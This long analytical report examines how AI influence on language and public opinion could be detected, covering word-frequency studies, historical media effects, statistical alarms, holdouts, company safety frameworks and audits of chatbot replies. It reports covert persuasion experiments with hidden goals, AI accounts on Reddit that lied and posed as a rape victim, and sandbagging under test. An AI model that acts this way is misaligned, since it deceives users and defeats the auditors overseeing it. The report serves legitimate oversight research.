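Anderson, Galpin and Juzek examined a smaller set of podcasts in *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025). They compared 22.1 million words of mostly unscripted conversation from before and after 2022, taking equal numbers of episodes from each podcast. Twenty words associated with AI became about 23% more common on a weighted average, while their synonyms hardly changed. But "crucial" and "realm", both well-known AI words, became significantly rarer, and the increase in "delve" was not statistically significant.

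The two studies disagree less about "delve" than this suggests, since Anderson and colleagues found a 47% increase and the larger study found 44%. But Anderson and colleagues' podcasts, with 22 million words of conversation, contained the word only about 30 times before 2022 and 50 times afterwards, so the increase they found could be due to chance.

### Scripts and ordinary changes in language

People who read a script aloud may be reading words that an AI wrote. Yakura and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in September 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, but Anderson and colleagues classify it as a study of scripted speech. The same applies to *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which found more AI-style words in about 1,000 conference presentations. Good evidence from unscripted speech therefore took longer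 than two years, although the change itself had occurred by then.

The podcast filter can miss scripted introductions and advertisements because its classifier analyses only the middle of each episode. The researchers also count any episode that contains the word at least once. Suppose that 2% of episodes would normally contain "delve". If AI-written introductions added the word to another nine episodes in every thousand, the share would rise by about 44%, even if nobody's spontaneous speech had changed.

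Ordinary language change is another possible cause. Many of the words that AI overuses were already becoming more common before 2022, and the companies that trained the models may have picked up a growing trend. Such trends can spread quickly without AI. McGill University's *Analysis of more than a century's worth of political speeches challenges theory* (2025) reports that speakers of all ages took up new meanings of words, with older speakers typically only two or three years behind younger ones.

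To check whether the words ChatGPT favours were already becoming more common, Yakura and colleagues repeated their analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates. Use of the words did not accelerate at those dates. This is evidence against a steady trend, but the words could still have come into fashion in 2023 by coincidence. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, Juzek says causality is "really hard to show" and thinks AI is more likely to be speeding up changes already under way.

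An experiment by Yakura and colleagues shows that a chatbot can change how people speak, at least briefly. In a picture-guessing game, 496 people talked with a chatbot that always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The researchers assigned the words at random, so neither scripts nor fashion can explain the difference. They didn't test whether the effect lasted until the next day.

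A chatbot may influence a user's style no more than another person would. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) found that people in real ChatGPT conversations adapted their style to the chatbot about as much as people adapt to each other. The main difference between a popular chatbot and a person is that the chatbot talks to far more people.

AI has probably had some influence on how people speak, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that scientists use AI to write.

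### A marker that stopped working

"Delve" was a useful marker only briefly. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, report that it became rarer in scientific abstracts soon after people pointed it out in early 2024, while less conspicuous words such as "significant" continued to spread. In science podcasts, the use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and later fell 15% below the synthetic control. Comparing only the years before ChatGPT with the latest months would miss this peak and suggest that AI had made people say "delve" less.

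Speakers may have avoided "delve" because it had come to sound like AI, but the models also changed. When Yakura and colleagues had models revise scientific abstracts, GPT-3.5 raised the odds that an abstract contained the word about 380-fold, while GPT-5 lowered them by about 30%. *How Did Writing Change At CHI* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a computing conference, therefore warns that a list of marker words validated for one year soon goes out of date.

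A change in vocabulary also need not mean that anything else has changed. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. Of 14,484 common English words, 796 surged in use after 2022 and 199 declined. Most other trends, such as how papers are organised and how varied their topics are, continued much as before. Word counts would have revealed AI's arrival in science early, but they would have been a poor measure of how much it had changed research.

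### Why detection was fast, and what opinion lacks

People publish papers and podcasts every day, and archives keep them with their dates. Style words had changed slowly for years, so researchers could project what would have happened next. ChatGPT's release gave them a precise start date, and its odd vocabulary gave them a marker. Researchers who study opinion, trust or values have only some of these advantages:

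| | Words | Political opinion | Trust and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent records | New text and speech every day | Frequent polls on a few subjects | Surveys, often a year or more apart |
| Long, stable baseline | Years of slow change | Long series for some questions, but news and campaigns move the answers | Long series in some countries, often with trends of their own |
| Sharp start date | ChatGPT's release | Known for a new product, but not for a hidden instruction | The same |
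| Distinctive marker | "Delve" and hundreds of other words | None | None |

The most serious problem is that an unusual word gives some indication of where it came from, but an opinion doesn't. Support for a tax cut looks the same whether a chatbot, a neighbour or a higher tax bill prompted it. Word counts can reveal AI's part in writing political texts, but they don't show whether AI changed what the politicians wanted. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) estimates that by 2026 over 15% of motions in the UK parliament and over 9% in the Swedish one contained at least one AI-generated paragraph.

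Word counts also draw on much larger samples than polls do. With over a million abstracts a year, the share of abstracts containing a given word has a standard error of at most 0.05 percentage points, compared with about 1.6 points in a poll of 1,000 people. The excess for "potential" was about 100 times its standard error. Yakura and colleagues could also choose from thousands of words to build a comparison for "delve", whereas a pollster has at most a few dozen regular questions, and a single event such as a recession can change the answers to many of them at once.

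Researchers could make up for part of this by testing the chatbots directly. Yakura and colleagues knew which words to count because they had asked ChatGPT to revise thousands of texts and recorded what it added. For opinion, researchers could use the repeated test prompts that Velez and colleagues suggest for auditors to learn which views to measure and from which date. They would still need to know who uses the chatbot and how often, because a national poll mixes users with non-users.

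## The delays compared, and how soon monitoring could notice a shift

Word counts revealed AI use in scientific writing within about 18 months. Credible causal evidence took much longer for most other kinds of influence. The table dates each causal estimate by its earliest known version, often a working paper.

| Case | Exposure began | Effect first measurable | First credible causal estimate | Estimated size | How contested |
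|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi-controlled radio | January 1933 | March 1933 | 2013 | 2.9 points of the vote | Historians disagree about how much propaganda mattered |
| Nazi schooling | 1933 | 1996 survey | 2012 | 4 to 6 points more committed antisemites | Moderately, because war and defeat affected the same children |
| Mediaset | 1980 | 1994 | 2015 | 0.85 points of the vote | Little, though the explanation is uncertain |
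| RTLM | July 1993 | April 1994 | 2009 | About 10% of participation in the genocide | Heavily |
| Fox News | October 1996 | 2000 | 2006 | 0.4 to 0.7 points of the vote in towns that carried it | The size is disputed, and corrected data give about 0.3 points |
| Facebook and students' mental health | February 2004 | Within two semesters | 2021 | 0.085 SD | The comparison between colleges is disputed |
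| Texas campaign advertisements | 2006 | Within days | 2011 | Large, but mostly gone a week later | Little |
| Russian posts on Twitter | 2015 | No effect detected | 2023 | Indistinguishable from zero | Effects through other channels remain possible |
| TikTok campaign in Romania | 2024 | Unknown | None | Unknown | Heavily |
| AI vocabulary in abstracts | November 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | At least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024 | Little |
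| Covert arguments by a chatbot | August 2026 | September 2026 | November 2026 | 0.034 SD | Barely distinguishable from zero |

The effect sizes are in different units, so they can't be ranked. Even a single study can sound more or less alarming depending on the unit. The 0.085 SD for Facebook comes from the same research that *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health* (Todesco, 2022) summarises as a 9% increase in depression and a 12% increase in generalised anxiety disorder.

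### Slow effects and slow research

Some effects were slow to appear. Some Italians had watched Mediaset for 14 years before the party it helped was founded. In other cases the effect came quickly but took decades to measure. Adena and colleagues estimate that if German radio had stopped broadcasting in January 1933, the Nazis would have won 41.0% of the vote in March instead of 43.9%. The difference is about a quarter of the party's gain since November. Historians had argued for decades about the power of Nazi propaganda, but nobody had systematically measured radio's effect on the vote before their study.

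The gap between the first measurable effect and the first causal estimate was 6 years for Fox News, 15 for RTLM, about 16 for Facebook, 21 for Mediaset and 80 for Nazi radio. In the chatbot experiment it was two months, because the researchers had chosen the comparison in advance.

Part of this research delay came from waiting for methods. The German, Italian and Rwandan studies all used software that predicts how hills weaken a broadcast signal. The US government had developed the software to plan radio frequencies. The economist Benjamin Olken used it in 2009 to study the effects of television in Indonesia, and the Italian study followed his example.

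Access to data was another obstacle. Durante and colleagues needed technical reports on each of the 1,710 transmitters Mediaset operated in 1985, and got them from the company. They had no data on where Mediaset's early viewers lived, so they used signal strength instead. Ash and colleagues had Fox News ratings for only four years between 2000 and 2020.

The cases also differ in how long the effect lasted, from about a week in Texas to about sixty years for Nazi schooling. But nearly all the credible estimates come from comparing people or places that had more exposure with those that had less. The main exception is AI vocabulary, where researchers could project each word's earlier frequency forwards.

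A monitoring programme that arranged its data and comparisons in advance could avoid most of the research delay. It would still have to wait for the effect to occur, and then for the effect to stand out from chance.

### An alarm that adds up small deviations

Suppose support for a policy has long been steady at 50%, and a monitoring programme polls 1,000 people every month. Each poll has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so no single poll can reliably reveal a one-point rise. A series of polls can, because chance errors tend to cancel out while a lasting rise does not.

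The cumulative-sum alarm, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s, keeps a running total of the deviations:

new sum = old sum + (poll − baseline − half the shift), or zero if the result is negative

To look for a one-point rise, the programme subtracts half a point each month:

| Month | Poll | Poll − 50 − 0.5 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.2% | +0.7 | 0.7 |
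| 2 | 48.9% | −1.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 52.0% | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 50.8% | +0.3 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 50.1% | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 52.3% | +1.8 | 3.2 |

If opinion has not changed, the subtraction keeps pulling the sum back towards zero. If support has risen by a point, the sum grows by an average of half a point a month. The alarm sounds when the sum reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower, as *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) explains. No rule avoids this trade-off, but *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) notes that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given average time between false alarms. This guarantee requires knowing in advance what the data look like before and after the change.

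The average delay is approximately:

delay ≈ 2 × ln(average time between false alarms) / (shift / SE)²

With monthly polls, both times are in months. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the general formula, which divides the logarithm by a measure of how much the data differ before and after the change. For a shift in an average with normally distributed errors, that measure is half of (shift / SE)², which explains the 2 in the formula.

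If the programme accepts one false alarm every ten years, the time between false alarms is 120 months, and its natural logarithm is 4.79. For a one-point shift and polls of 1,000 people, (shift / SE)² is 0.4, so the delay is 2 × 4.79 / 0.4, or about 24 months.

| Monthly poll | Typical error | Delay by the formula | Delay by a finer approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people | 1.6 points | 24 months | 12 months |
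| 10,000 people | 0.5 points | 2.4 months | 2.3 months |
| Any size, if other errors keep the total at 2 points | 2 points | 38 months | 16 months |

The last column uses a correction by the statistician David Siegmund. The simple formula is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare, and here it overestimates the delay. In the first row, the simple formula corresponds to a threshold of 12 points, which the sum reaches after 24 months at half a point a month. With a threshold that high, false alarms would occur about once a century. A threshold of about 6.5 points is enough to limit them to one every ten years, and it halves the delay.

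The simple formula gives a total of about 24,000 interviews for polls of either size. Halving the shift quadruples the delay, so small shifts quickly become impractical to detect. Fox News's estimated effect on the national vote in 2000 was about 0.2 points. With monthly polls of 1,000 people, an alarm tuned to a shift that small would sound after just under five years on average if the shift had happened and after ten years if it hadn't, so the alarm would be weak evidence of a shift.

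### How wrong real polls are

The 38-month figure assumes a total error of 2 points, because larger samples don't remove every kind of error. For example, supporters of one side may be less willing to answer, and interviewing ten times as many people won't change that.

Comparing election polls with the eventual vote reveals their total error. *Survey Statistics* (2026) describes an analysis by Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman of 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 US state-level elections. The typical error was about 3.5 points, roughly twice what most reported margins of error implied. Polls of the same election also tended to be wrong in the same direction, by about 2 points on average, so averaging them would not have removed this shared error.

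AAPOR (2022), the US association of polling researchers, found that national polls from the final two weeks of the 2020 presidential campaign were off by an average of 4.5 points on the margin between the candidates. That corresponds to a little over 2 points on each candidate's share.

These figures make 2 points a reasonable assumption, but only changes in the error affect an alarm. If a pollster overstates support by 3 points every month, the baseline is also 3 points too high, and the alarm works normally. A programme that never altered its methods might therefore do better than 38 months, but it could also do worse, because a change in who agrees to answer looks exactly like a change in opinion.

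### When opinion does not jump and stay

The formula describes a sudden shift that lasts. If the same one-point rise takes five years, the sum doesn't start to grow on average until support is half a point above the baseline, two and a half years in. Without chance fluctuations, the sum would reach the 12-point threshold after 69 months. A programme that regularly updated its baseline might never notice the rise, because each new baseline would include part of it.

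Fading effects are even harder to detect. If support rises by one point and the effect then halves every two months, it adds less than a point to the sum before it shrinks below the amount subtracted each month.

Opinion also moves for reasons unrelated to the influence in question. If support moves randomly up or down by a typical 0.3 points a month, it will usually be about 1.5 points from its starting point after two years. That is larger than the shift the programme is meant to detect, and bigger polls would only measure this random movement more precisely. The alarm would go off more often, and many times it would be responding to a real change that no chatbot had caused.

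If nobody knows which opinions to watch, a monitoring programme must track many. With 100 topics and one false alarm per topic every ten years, it would have ten false alarms a year. Reducing the total to one every ten years would mean allowing each topic just one every thousand years. This would only roughly double the delay for polls of 1,000, from 24 to 47 months, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the time allowed between false alarms. The programme would still miss shifts on any topic left out of the polls.

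Finally, opposite effects can cancel out in the average, as they largely did in the covert chatbot experiment. A programme could track supporters and opponents separately, but splitting a poll of 1,000 people into two groups of 500 doubles the time needed to detect a shift of a given size in either group. The programme would also have to know which groups to separate.

### Why an alarm does not identify a cause

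The alarm only indicates that the answers have moved away from the baseline. The last month in which the sum was zero roughly dates the start of the movement, and investigators could look for a change in an AI system around then. But companies update their systems often. If the main chatbots together receive an update every month, every shift in opinion begins within a month of an update, whatever caused it.

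To find the cause, investigators would need people or places the influence had not reached. Mediaset reached almost the whole population within about ten years of its launch, and Fox News reached the vast majority of cable subscribers within eight. Facebook reached all the colleges in the mental-health study in less than two years. According to the American Economic Association's *Social media and depression*, the share of US adults using social media rose from 5% in 2005 to 79% in 2019. The few who still did not use it were hardly a typical comparison group.

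A new AI model or a change to a chatbot's instructions can reach all of the chatbot's users on the day it is released. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. If a company made a less blatant change for everyone at once, difference-in-differences would have no users who received the change later to serve as a comparison. People who don't use the chatbot are a poor substitute, because they differ from users in age, work and interests, and the same news can affect the two groups differently.

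### Keeping some people unexposed

A company can preserve a comparison by randomly choosing a holdout group that keeps the old version. Large platforms already do this for commercial reasons. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms withhold experimental changes from a group of users to measure their combined long-term effect. By 2022, one such group at Meta had gone without advertisements in its News Feeds for more than nine years, according to Kellogg Insight's *Everyone Hates Ads on Social Media. Or Do They?* Researchers could then survey the group to find out whether the advertisements had made Facebook less valuable to its users.

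Detecting a one-point difference in opinion would take about 39,000 survey answers from the holdout group and as many from everyone else, according to the sample-size formula for experiments. The total is about three times the 24,000 interviews needed for the alarm, but the company could collect all the answers in one month, and random assignment would identify the cause. Errors that affect both groups equally, such as a badly worded question, would largely cancel out.

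The comparison is valid only if the new version doesn't affect the holdout group. People who keep the old chatbot may still hear the new one's arguments from friends, or use a competitor with the same slant. The comparison also measures only the difference between the two versions. If both lean the same way, the difference could be zero while both are changing opinion. When a company keeps updating the new version, the result reflects the whole sequence of updates. *Evaluating for the long term* lists this among the unsolved problems of long experiments. Companies would also be reluctant to leave people for years with a version that had known safety faults.

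A staggered release is easier to accept because everybody gets the new version eventually. If the company randomly chooses which users or regions go first, the later ones serve as a comparison until they get it. This works only if early users don't influence later ones and people don't change their behaviour because they expect the release. A four-week head start can reveal only the effect of four extra weeks of exposure. That may be enough if the effect lasts, as it did in Italy, where a head start of about three years was still visible in votes more than two decades later. The comparison would miss an effect that takes a year to begin, unless the extra weeks made a lasting difference.

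### Linking usage records to surveys

Without an experiment, researchers could ask people for permission to link their chatbot records to their answers to repeated surveys. The study of Russian posts on Twitter did something similar. Linked records would show who discussed a subject with a chatbot, what replies they got and whether their views changed afterwards.

To treat the link as an effect, researchers must assume that heavy and light users would otherwise have changed in the same way. But someone who asks a chatbot about immigration every day may already be changing their mind about it. Comparisons that rely on this kind of assumption have a poor record, as Facebook's advertising experiments showed. *Evaluating for the long term* describes a 21-month experiment at Pandora in which several standard non-experimental methods gave biased estimates of advertising's long-term effects, sometimes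 with the wrong sign.

Linked records are more useful alongside an experiment, because researchers could then check whether opinion changed most among people whose chatbot had raised the subject. Researchers could also use the records after an alarm to rule out explanations that require far more exposure than people had.

### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

Even with a good experiment, researchers may have to wait years to measure the outcome that matters. The economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed shortening the wait with a surrogate index, which predicts a long-term outcome from several short-term ones. Researchers first use past data to learn how the early measures relate to the late outcome. Then they run a short experiment, use each participant's early measures to predict their late outcome, and compare the average predictions for the treatment and control groups.

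In the invented country with the flu vaccine, suppose people whose trust in the vaccine was ten points lower in spring had always been two percentage points less likely to get it in autumn. If an experiment in April finds that a chatbot lowers trust by five points, the index predicts a fall in vaccination of one percentage point, six months before anyone can observe it.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method. The groups in the experiment must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The chatbot must affect vaccination only through the early measures. And the relationship between early and late outcomes must be the same in the experiment as in the past data.

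The second assumption fails if the chatbot leaves trust unchanged but persuades people that getting an appointment is too much trouble, and the index would then miss the effect. Hidden causes can also make the index exaggerate what a loss of trust would do. For example, if people in poor health both distrust the vaccine and struggle to reach a clinic, some of the past link between trust and vaccination isn't due to trust. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such confounding can produce the "surrogate paradox", in which the early measures improve while the long-term outcome gets worse.

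The method has worked well in business. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from a surrogate index after the first month were indistinguishable from those based on the revenue customers generated over 18 months. A much simpler proxy is often enough. *Evaluating for the long term* reports that in 200 Netflix experiments, the decision suggested after two weeks matched the one suggested after two months in 95% of cases.

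But the same review describes a Facebook experiment that would have misled anyone who stopped early. The company removed some quality checks from its ranking of posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The review's contributors, mostly from technology companies, consider such reversals rare but more likely when a change affects content quality. They also warn that an index learned from one kind of experiment may fail for another, and that a permanent change breaks the method's usual assumptions because it keeps affecting people after the early measurements.

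Few experiments on political influence have run long enough to build an index from. Between 14% and nearly all of an AI conversation's effect has remained after weeks or months, so an immediate change in opinion is a weak guide to the lasting one. In Italy, an index based on earlier votes would have predicted that early access to Mediaset made no difference in 1994. Tests of numeracy or interest in politics might have given some warning, but no past data could have linked the results to votes for a party that did not yet exist.

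## Checking AI systems directly or watching society for harm

A monitoring programme that polls 1,000 people a month may need a year or more to detect a one-point shift in opinion. Testing how an AI system behaves can take days, and the company policies and EU rules on manipulation rely mainly on checks of this kind. They differ over whether the checks should happen before or after a model's release.

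### OpenAI stops testing for persuasion before release

In December 2023 OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework, a policy for judging whether new models were safe enough to release. Under it, OpenAI graded each model's risk from low to critical for cybersecurity, autonomy, persuasion, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* reports that by April 2025, recent models had reached "medium" for persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, add that OpenAI had promised not to release any model above medium risk, so the next grade up could have stopped a release.

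On 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three other ways of handling it: the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave; limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying; and investigations into misuse.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the reasons. The company now tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to cause in the same way with existing tools, and either immediate or beyond remedy. A harm counts as "severe" if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria, but did not specify which ones it failed. It also wrote that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level".

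Severity alone is not an obvious reason to exclude persuasion. Even if the true number is only a tenth of the disputed estimate for Rwanda's RTLM, the radio station drew thousands of people into a genocide. The requirement that harm be immediate or beyond remedy is a more likely obstacle. A change in opinion that builds over ten years isn't immediate, and nobody can know in advance whether it can be reversed. A company that applies this test will tend to overlook slow harms, however large they become.

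Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch of Brookings said it ignored the danger to children and to people in authoritarian states. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, objects that OpenAI did not even keep persuasion as a "research category", its label for risks that need more study before it can track them. The objection is strong because OpenAI gave that status to five other risks, including nuclear weapons. A safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the company, telling Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a chemical attack. Persuasion can also lead people to give up a conspiracy theory.

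Misuse investigations examine what customers do with ChatGPT, not what the public comes to believe. So OpenAI had moved from testing before release to monitoring use, but both check the process rather than the social outcome. The investigations also look for customers who break the rules, so they could miss any political slant in the chatbot's ordinary replies, since no customer would have broken a rule.

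OpenAI held much the same position in late 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and EU rules, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The company estimates the probability and severity of the other three, but calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no risk levels for it. It argues that monitoring after release may work better than tests beforehand. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new Preparedness Framework was coming, but the reason was the hacking ability of a model called Astra. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the Preparedness Framework's April 2025 version.

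### Google's threshold and the EU's rules

Google DeepMind announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to an extent that makes severe harm more likely.

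Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and later versions if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier assessment. It also sets an alert level below the capability threshold. When a model reaches the alert level, Google works out how close it is to the threshold and plans a response. Once a model reaches the threshold, Google releases it only after internal reviewers accept a documented argument that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. The reviewers may consider whether a competitor already offers a similar model with weaker safeguards.

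Google also calls its threshold exploratory and doesn't say how large a "substantial" change is. It recommends only moderately strict protection against theft for such models, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. Slow harm leaves more time to respond, but people may not notice it until most of that time has passed, as Mediaset's effect on Italian votes shows.

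The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative techniques. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only if a technique causes significant harm or is likely to. Researchers can't ethically cause significant harm in an experiment, so they have to infer its likelihood from much smaller effects.

A voluntary code of practice under the Act covers general-purpose models. Goldman and Kahn reported that in April 2025 some members of the European Parliament were worried that the latest draft had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy optional. The *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample policy by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the code's third draft and does include harmful manipulation. A later version (2025) treats it as one of four main risks that a developer should assess. In practice, the code seems to leave companies a good deal of freedom,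 since OpenAI includes its "exploratory" approach in its public summary under the code.

| | Subject of the check | Timing | Response to a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | How customers use its products | After release | Ban the accounts |
| Google | Whether a model can substantially change beliefs and behaviour | Before first release, and after major improvements | Withhold the model until the remaining risk is acceptable |
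| EU code, as in METR's sample policy | Systemic risks, including harmful manipulation | Throughout a model's life | Add safeguards when the risk is unacceptable |

### Tests on people and on simulated users

In Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a DeepMind representative said the company's new manipulation tests included human participants. Akbulut and colleagues describe these tests, which involved 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Some participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. Others read cards that also favoured one side. For one group, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. They then recorded whether participants changed their minds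 and whether they would sign a petition or give up part of a cash bonus.

The AI conversations had more effect than the cards on three of four public policy measures. Telling the model to manipulate people made no significant difference. A check that counted only manipulative techniques could therefore pass a model that was just as persuasive without them.

Other evidence suggests that AI systems can persuade without tricks. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI raised nearly three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did. But when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. Its advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. An auditor can easily measure that but can't treat it as a warning sign,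 because many users want long, informative replies.

Automated tests replace the participants with another AI model. *CogManip* (2026) evaluated 13 models, with GPT-4o acting as both the human user and the judge. Tests like this are practical to repeat after every update. Akbulut and colleagues object that manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their mind, which a test with a simulated user can't show. Automated tests are therefore better for comparing how models behave than for estimating their effect on people.

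### How an audit of chatbot replies works

Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders can detect covert persuasion because it has to appear in what a chatbot says. An auditor can look for it without waiting for anyone's opinion to change.

The auditor begins with prompts that resemble ordinary use, such as a request for help with a household budget. Chatbots vary their answers, so the auditor sends many versions of each prompt and stores the replies. After an update, the auditor sends the same prompts again. A classifier counts the replies that argue for one side of a chosen issue, and the auditor compares their share before and after the update.

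Suppose 1% of replies favoured a basic income before an update and 5% do so afterwards. The number of replies needed from each version is about:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and 7.84 comes from the same conventional error rates as the formula for advertising experiments. The formula gives about 280 replies per version. Testing 1,000 topics with an overall false-alarm risk of 5% would take about 860 replies per version for each topic, or 1.7 million in total. A large company could manage that easily, but a small research group might struggle to pay for it.

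The test accounts also need to resemble real users. In the covert chatbot experiment, which way the chatbot argued depended on each person's existing view, so auditors would need accounts with different opinions and histories. Velez and colleagues used a more realistic method to predict how often their chatbot would raise its topic. They replayed participants' earlier conversations with the covert instruction switched on and examined the new replies. A company could do the same before each update, using conversations from users who had agreed to this use.

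Anyone with a subscription can do a basic audit if they collected replies before the change. Auditors need the chatbot's hidden instructions and update history to explain the change, and usage logs to find out how many people it affected. They also need some assurance that their accounts are treated the same as everyone else's, because a company could recognise those accounts and exempt them from the change. A model might also behave differently when tested. OpenAI calls this "sandbagging" and lists it as a research category.

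A chatbot's replies can change for legitimate reasons. For example, it may describe a tax differently because parliament has just amended it. Checking for changes would also miss a chatbot that had favoured one side since its release. To detect that bias, auditors would have to compare the chatbot with others or agree on what a balanced answer looks like.

### What direct checks can miss

Laboratory tests can greatly overstate a chatbot's influence in ordinary use, as the covert experiment's tenfold gap suggests, but they can also understate it. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) compares two tests of GPT-4o based on a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. When OpenAI had contractors rate the model's arguments, it ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers from Zurich secretly let it post on the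 forum, it reached the 98th. Its accounts lied freely, and one pretended to be a rape victim, which few ethics committees would permit in a laboratory. But the OpenAI test measured how good the arguments seemed, while the Zurich test measured whether they changed minds, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

An audit also covers only the topics its designers thought to include. Velez and colleagues note that a company that tried to push users generally to the left or right would be easier to catch, because its chatbot's replies would change on many subjects at once. An audit could miss a narrow campaign on an obscure regulation, or a slant that appeared only after months of personal conversation, which outsiders can't easily imitate. Reading real conversations would help but would intrude on people's privacy.

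The hardest effects to detect would come from replies with nothing wrong in them. A chatbot could answer every question accurately and fairly, but be so convenient that after ten years its users read less and have lost interest in politics. No study has shown this happening, but it would resemble Durante and colleagues' explanation of Mediaset's effect on children. Because the chatbot could pass every manipulation test, only long-term studies of its users could reveal the harm.

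### If AI is so persuasive, where are the effects?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's persuasive power, as measured in experiments, has not carried over to the real world. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that and lost heavily. If the advertisements had worked, Tadepalli would have expected Republicans to beat their polls, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points. When one campaign used a chatbot to text voters, only 1.7% replied, and 10–20% of those who did stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

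Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI can persuade people but thinks the harder part is getting their attention. Simon cites an estimate that, once campaigns have paid to reach voters, a chatbot costs $48–75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful but hardly enough to transform elections.

The text-message figures support Simon's point. If a campaign contacted a million voters at those rates, 17,000 would reply and 1,700–3,400 would stay for an hour. Even if one in ten of those who stayed changed their vote, the campaign would gain only 170–340 votes from them. However, we can't infer much from this estimate, or from the earlier test with a dollar reward, about chatbots that people already use every day.

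The election results are weaker evidence than they seem. At the earlier estimate of 6 votes per $1,000 of television advertising, the Republicans' extra spending on AI-made advertisements would have gained them about 900,000 votes, or 0.9 points of the margin in an election with 100 million voters. Polls had missed by a similar four or five points in 2020, so a 0.9-point effect could easily disappear in the polling error. An effect would probably need to reach eight points or more to stand out. It would also have to occur after the final polls, because those would already include any earlier change of mind. The results also come from advertisements, so they can't settle how persuasive an AI conversation is.

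Tadepalli also points out that none of the five campaigns in OpenAI's first report on influence operations rated above Category Two on the Breakout Scale. OpenAI has since rated one campaign at Category Five, but the scale measures how far a campaign spreads, not whether it persuades people.

| Evidence | Effect it would probably have revealed | Effect it could have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Polls and results in the 2026 midterms | A late swing of eight points or more | A one-point swing, or persuasion before the final polls |
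| Breakout Scale ratings | Posts that spread widely | Private conversations |
| Covert chatbot experiment | A rise in support of more than about four points in eight weeks | A smaller rise, or one that takes years |

The last row comes from the experiment's yes-or-no question about basic income, where the confidence interval ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points. This is the best direct evidence so far, and it makes a large effect from similar covert remarks unlikely. It does not rule out a shift of one or two points, which would be enough to decide a close election. The national effect of Fox News in 2000 was even smaller, and nobody could have found it by comparing the polls with the result. The missing evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI already sways whole electorates by large amounts, but it does not show that AI has no effect.

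### Counting how often persuasion reaches people

Velez and colleagues recommend measuring how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use. A company could randomly sample conversations and count those in which its chatbot argued for one side of a contested question. It could then publish the totals, including the number of different people involved, without publishing any conversations.

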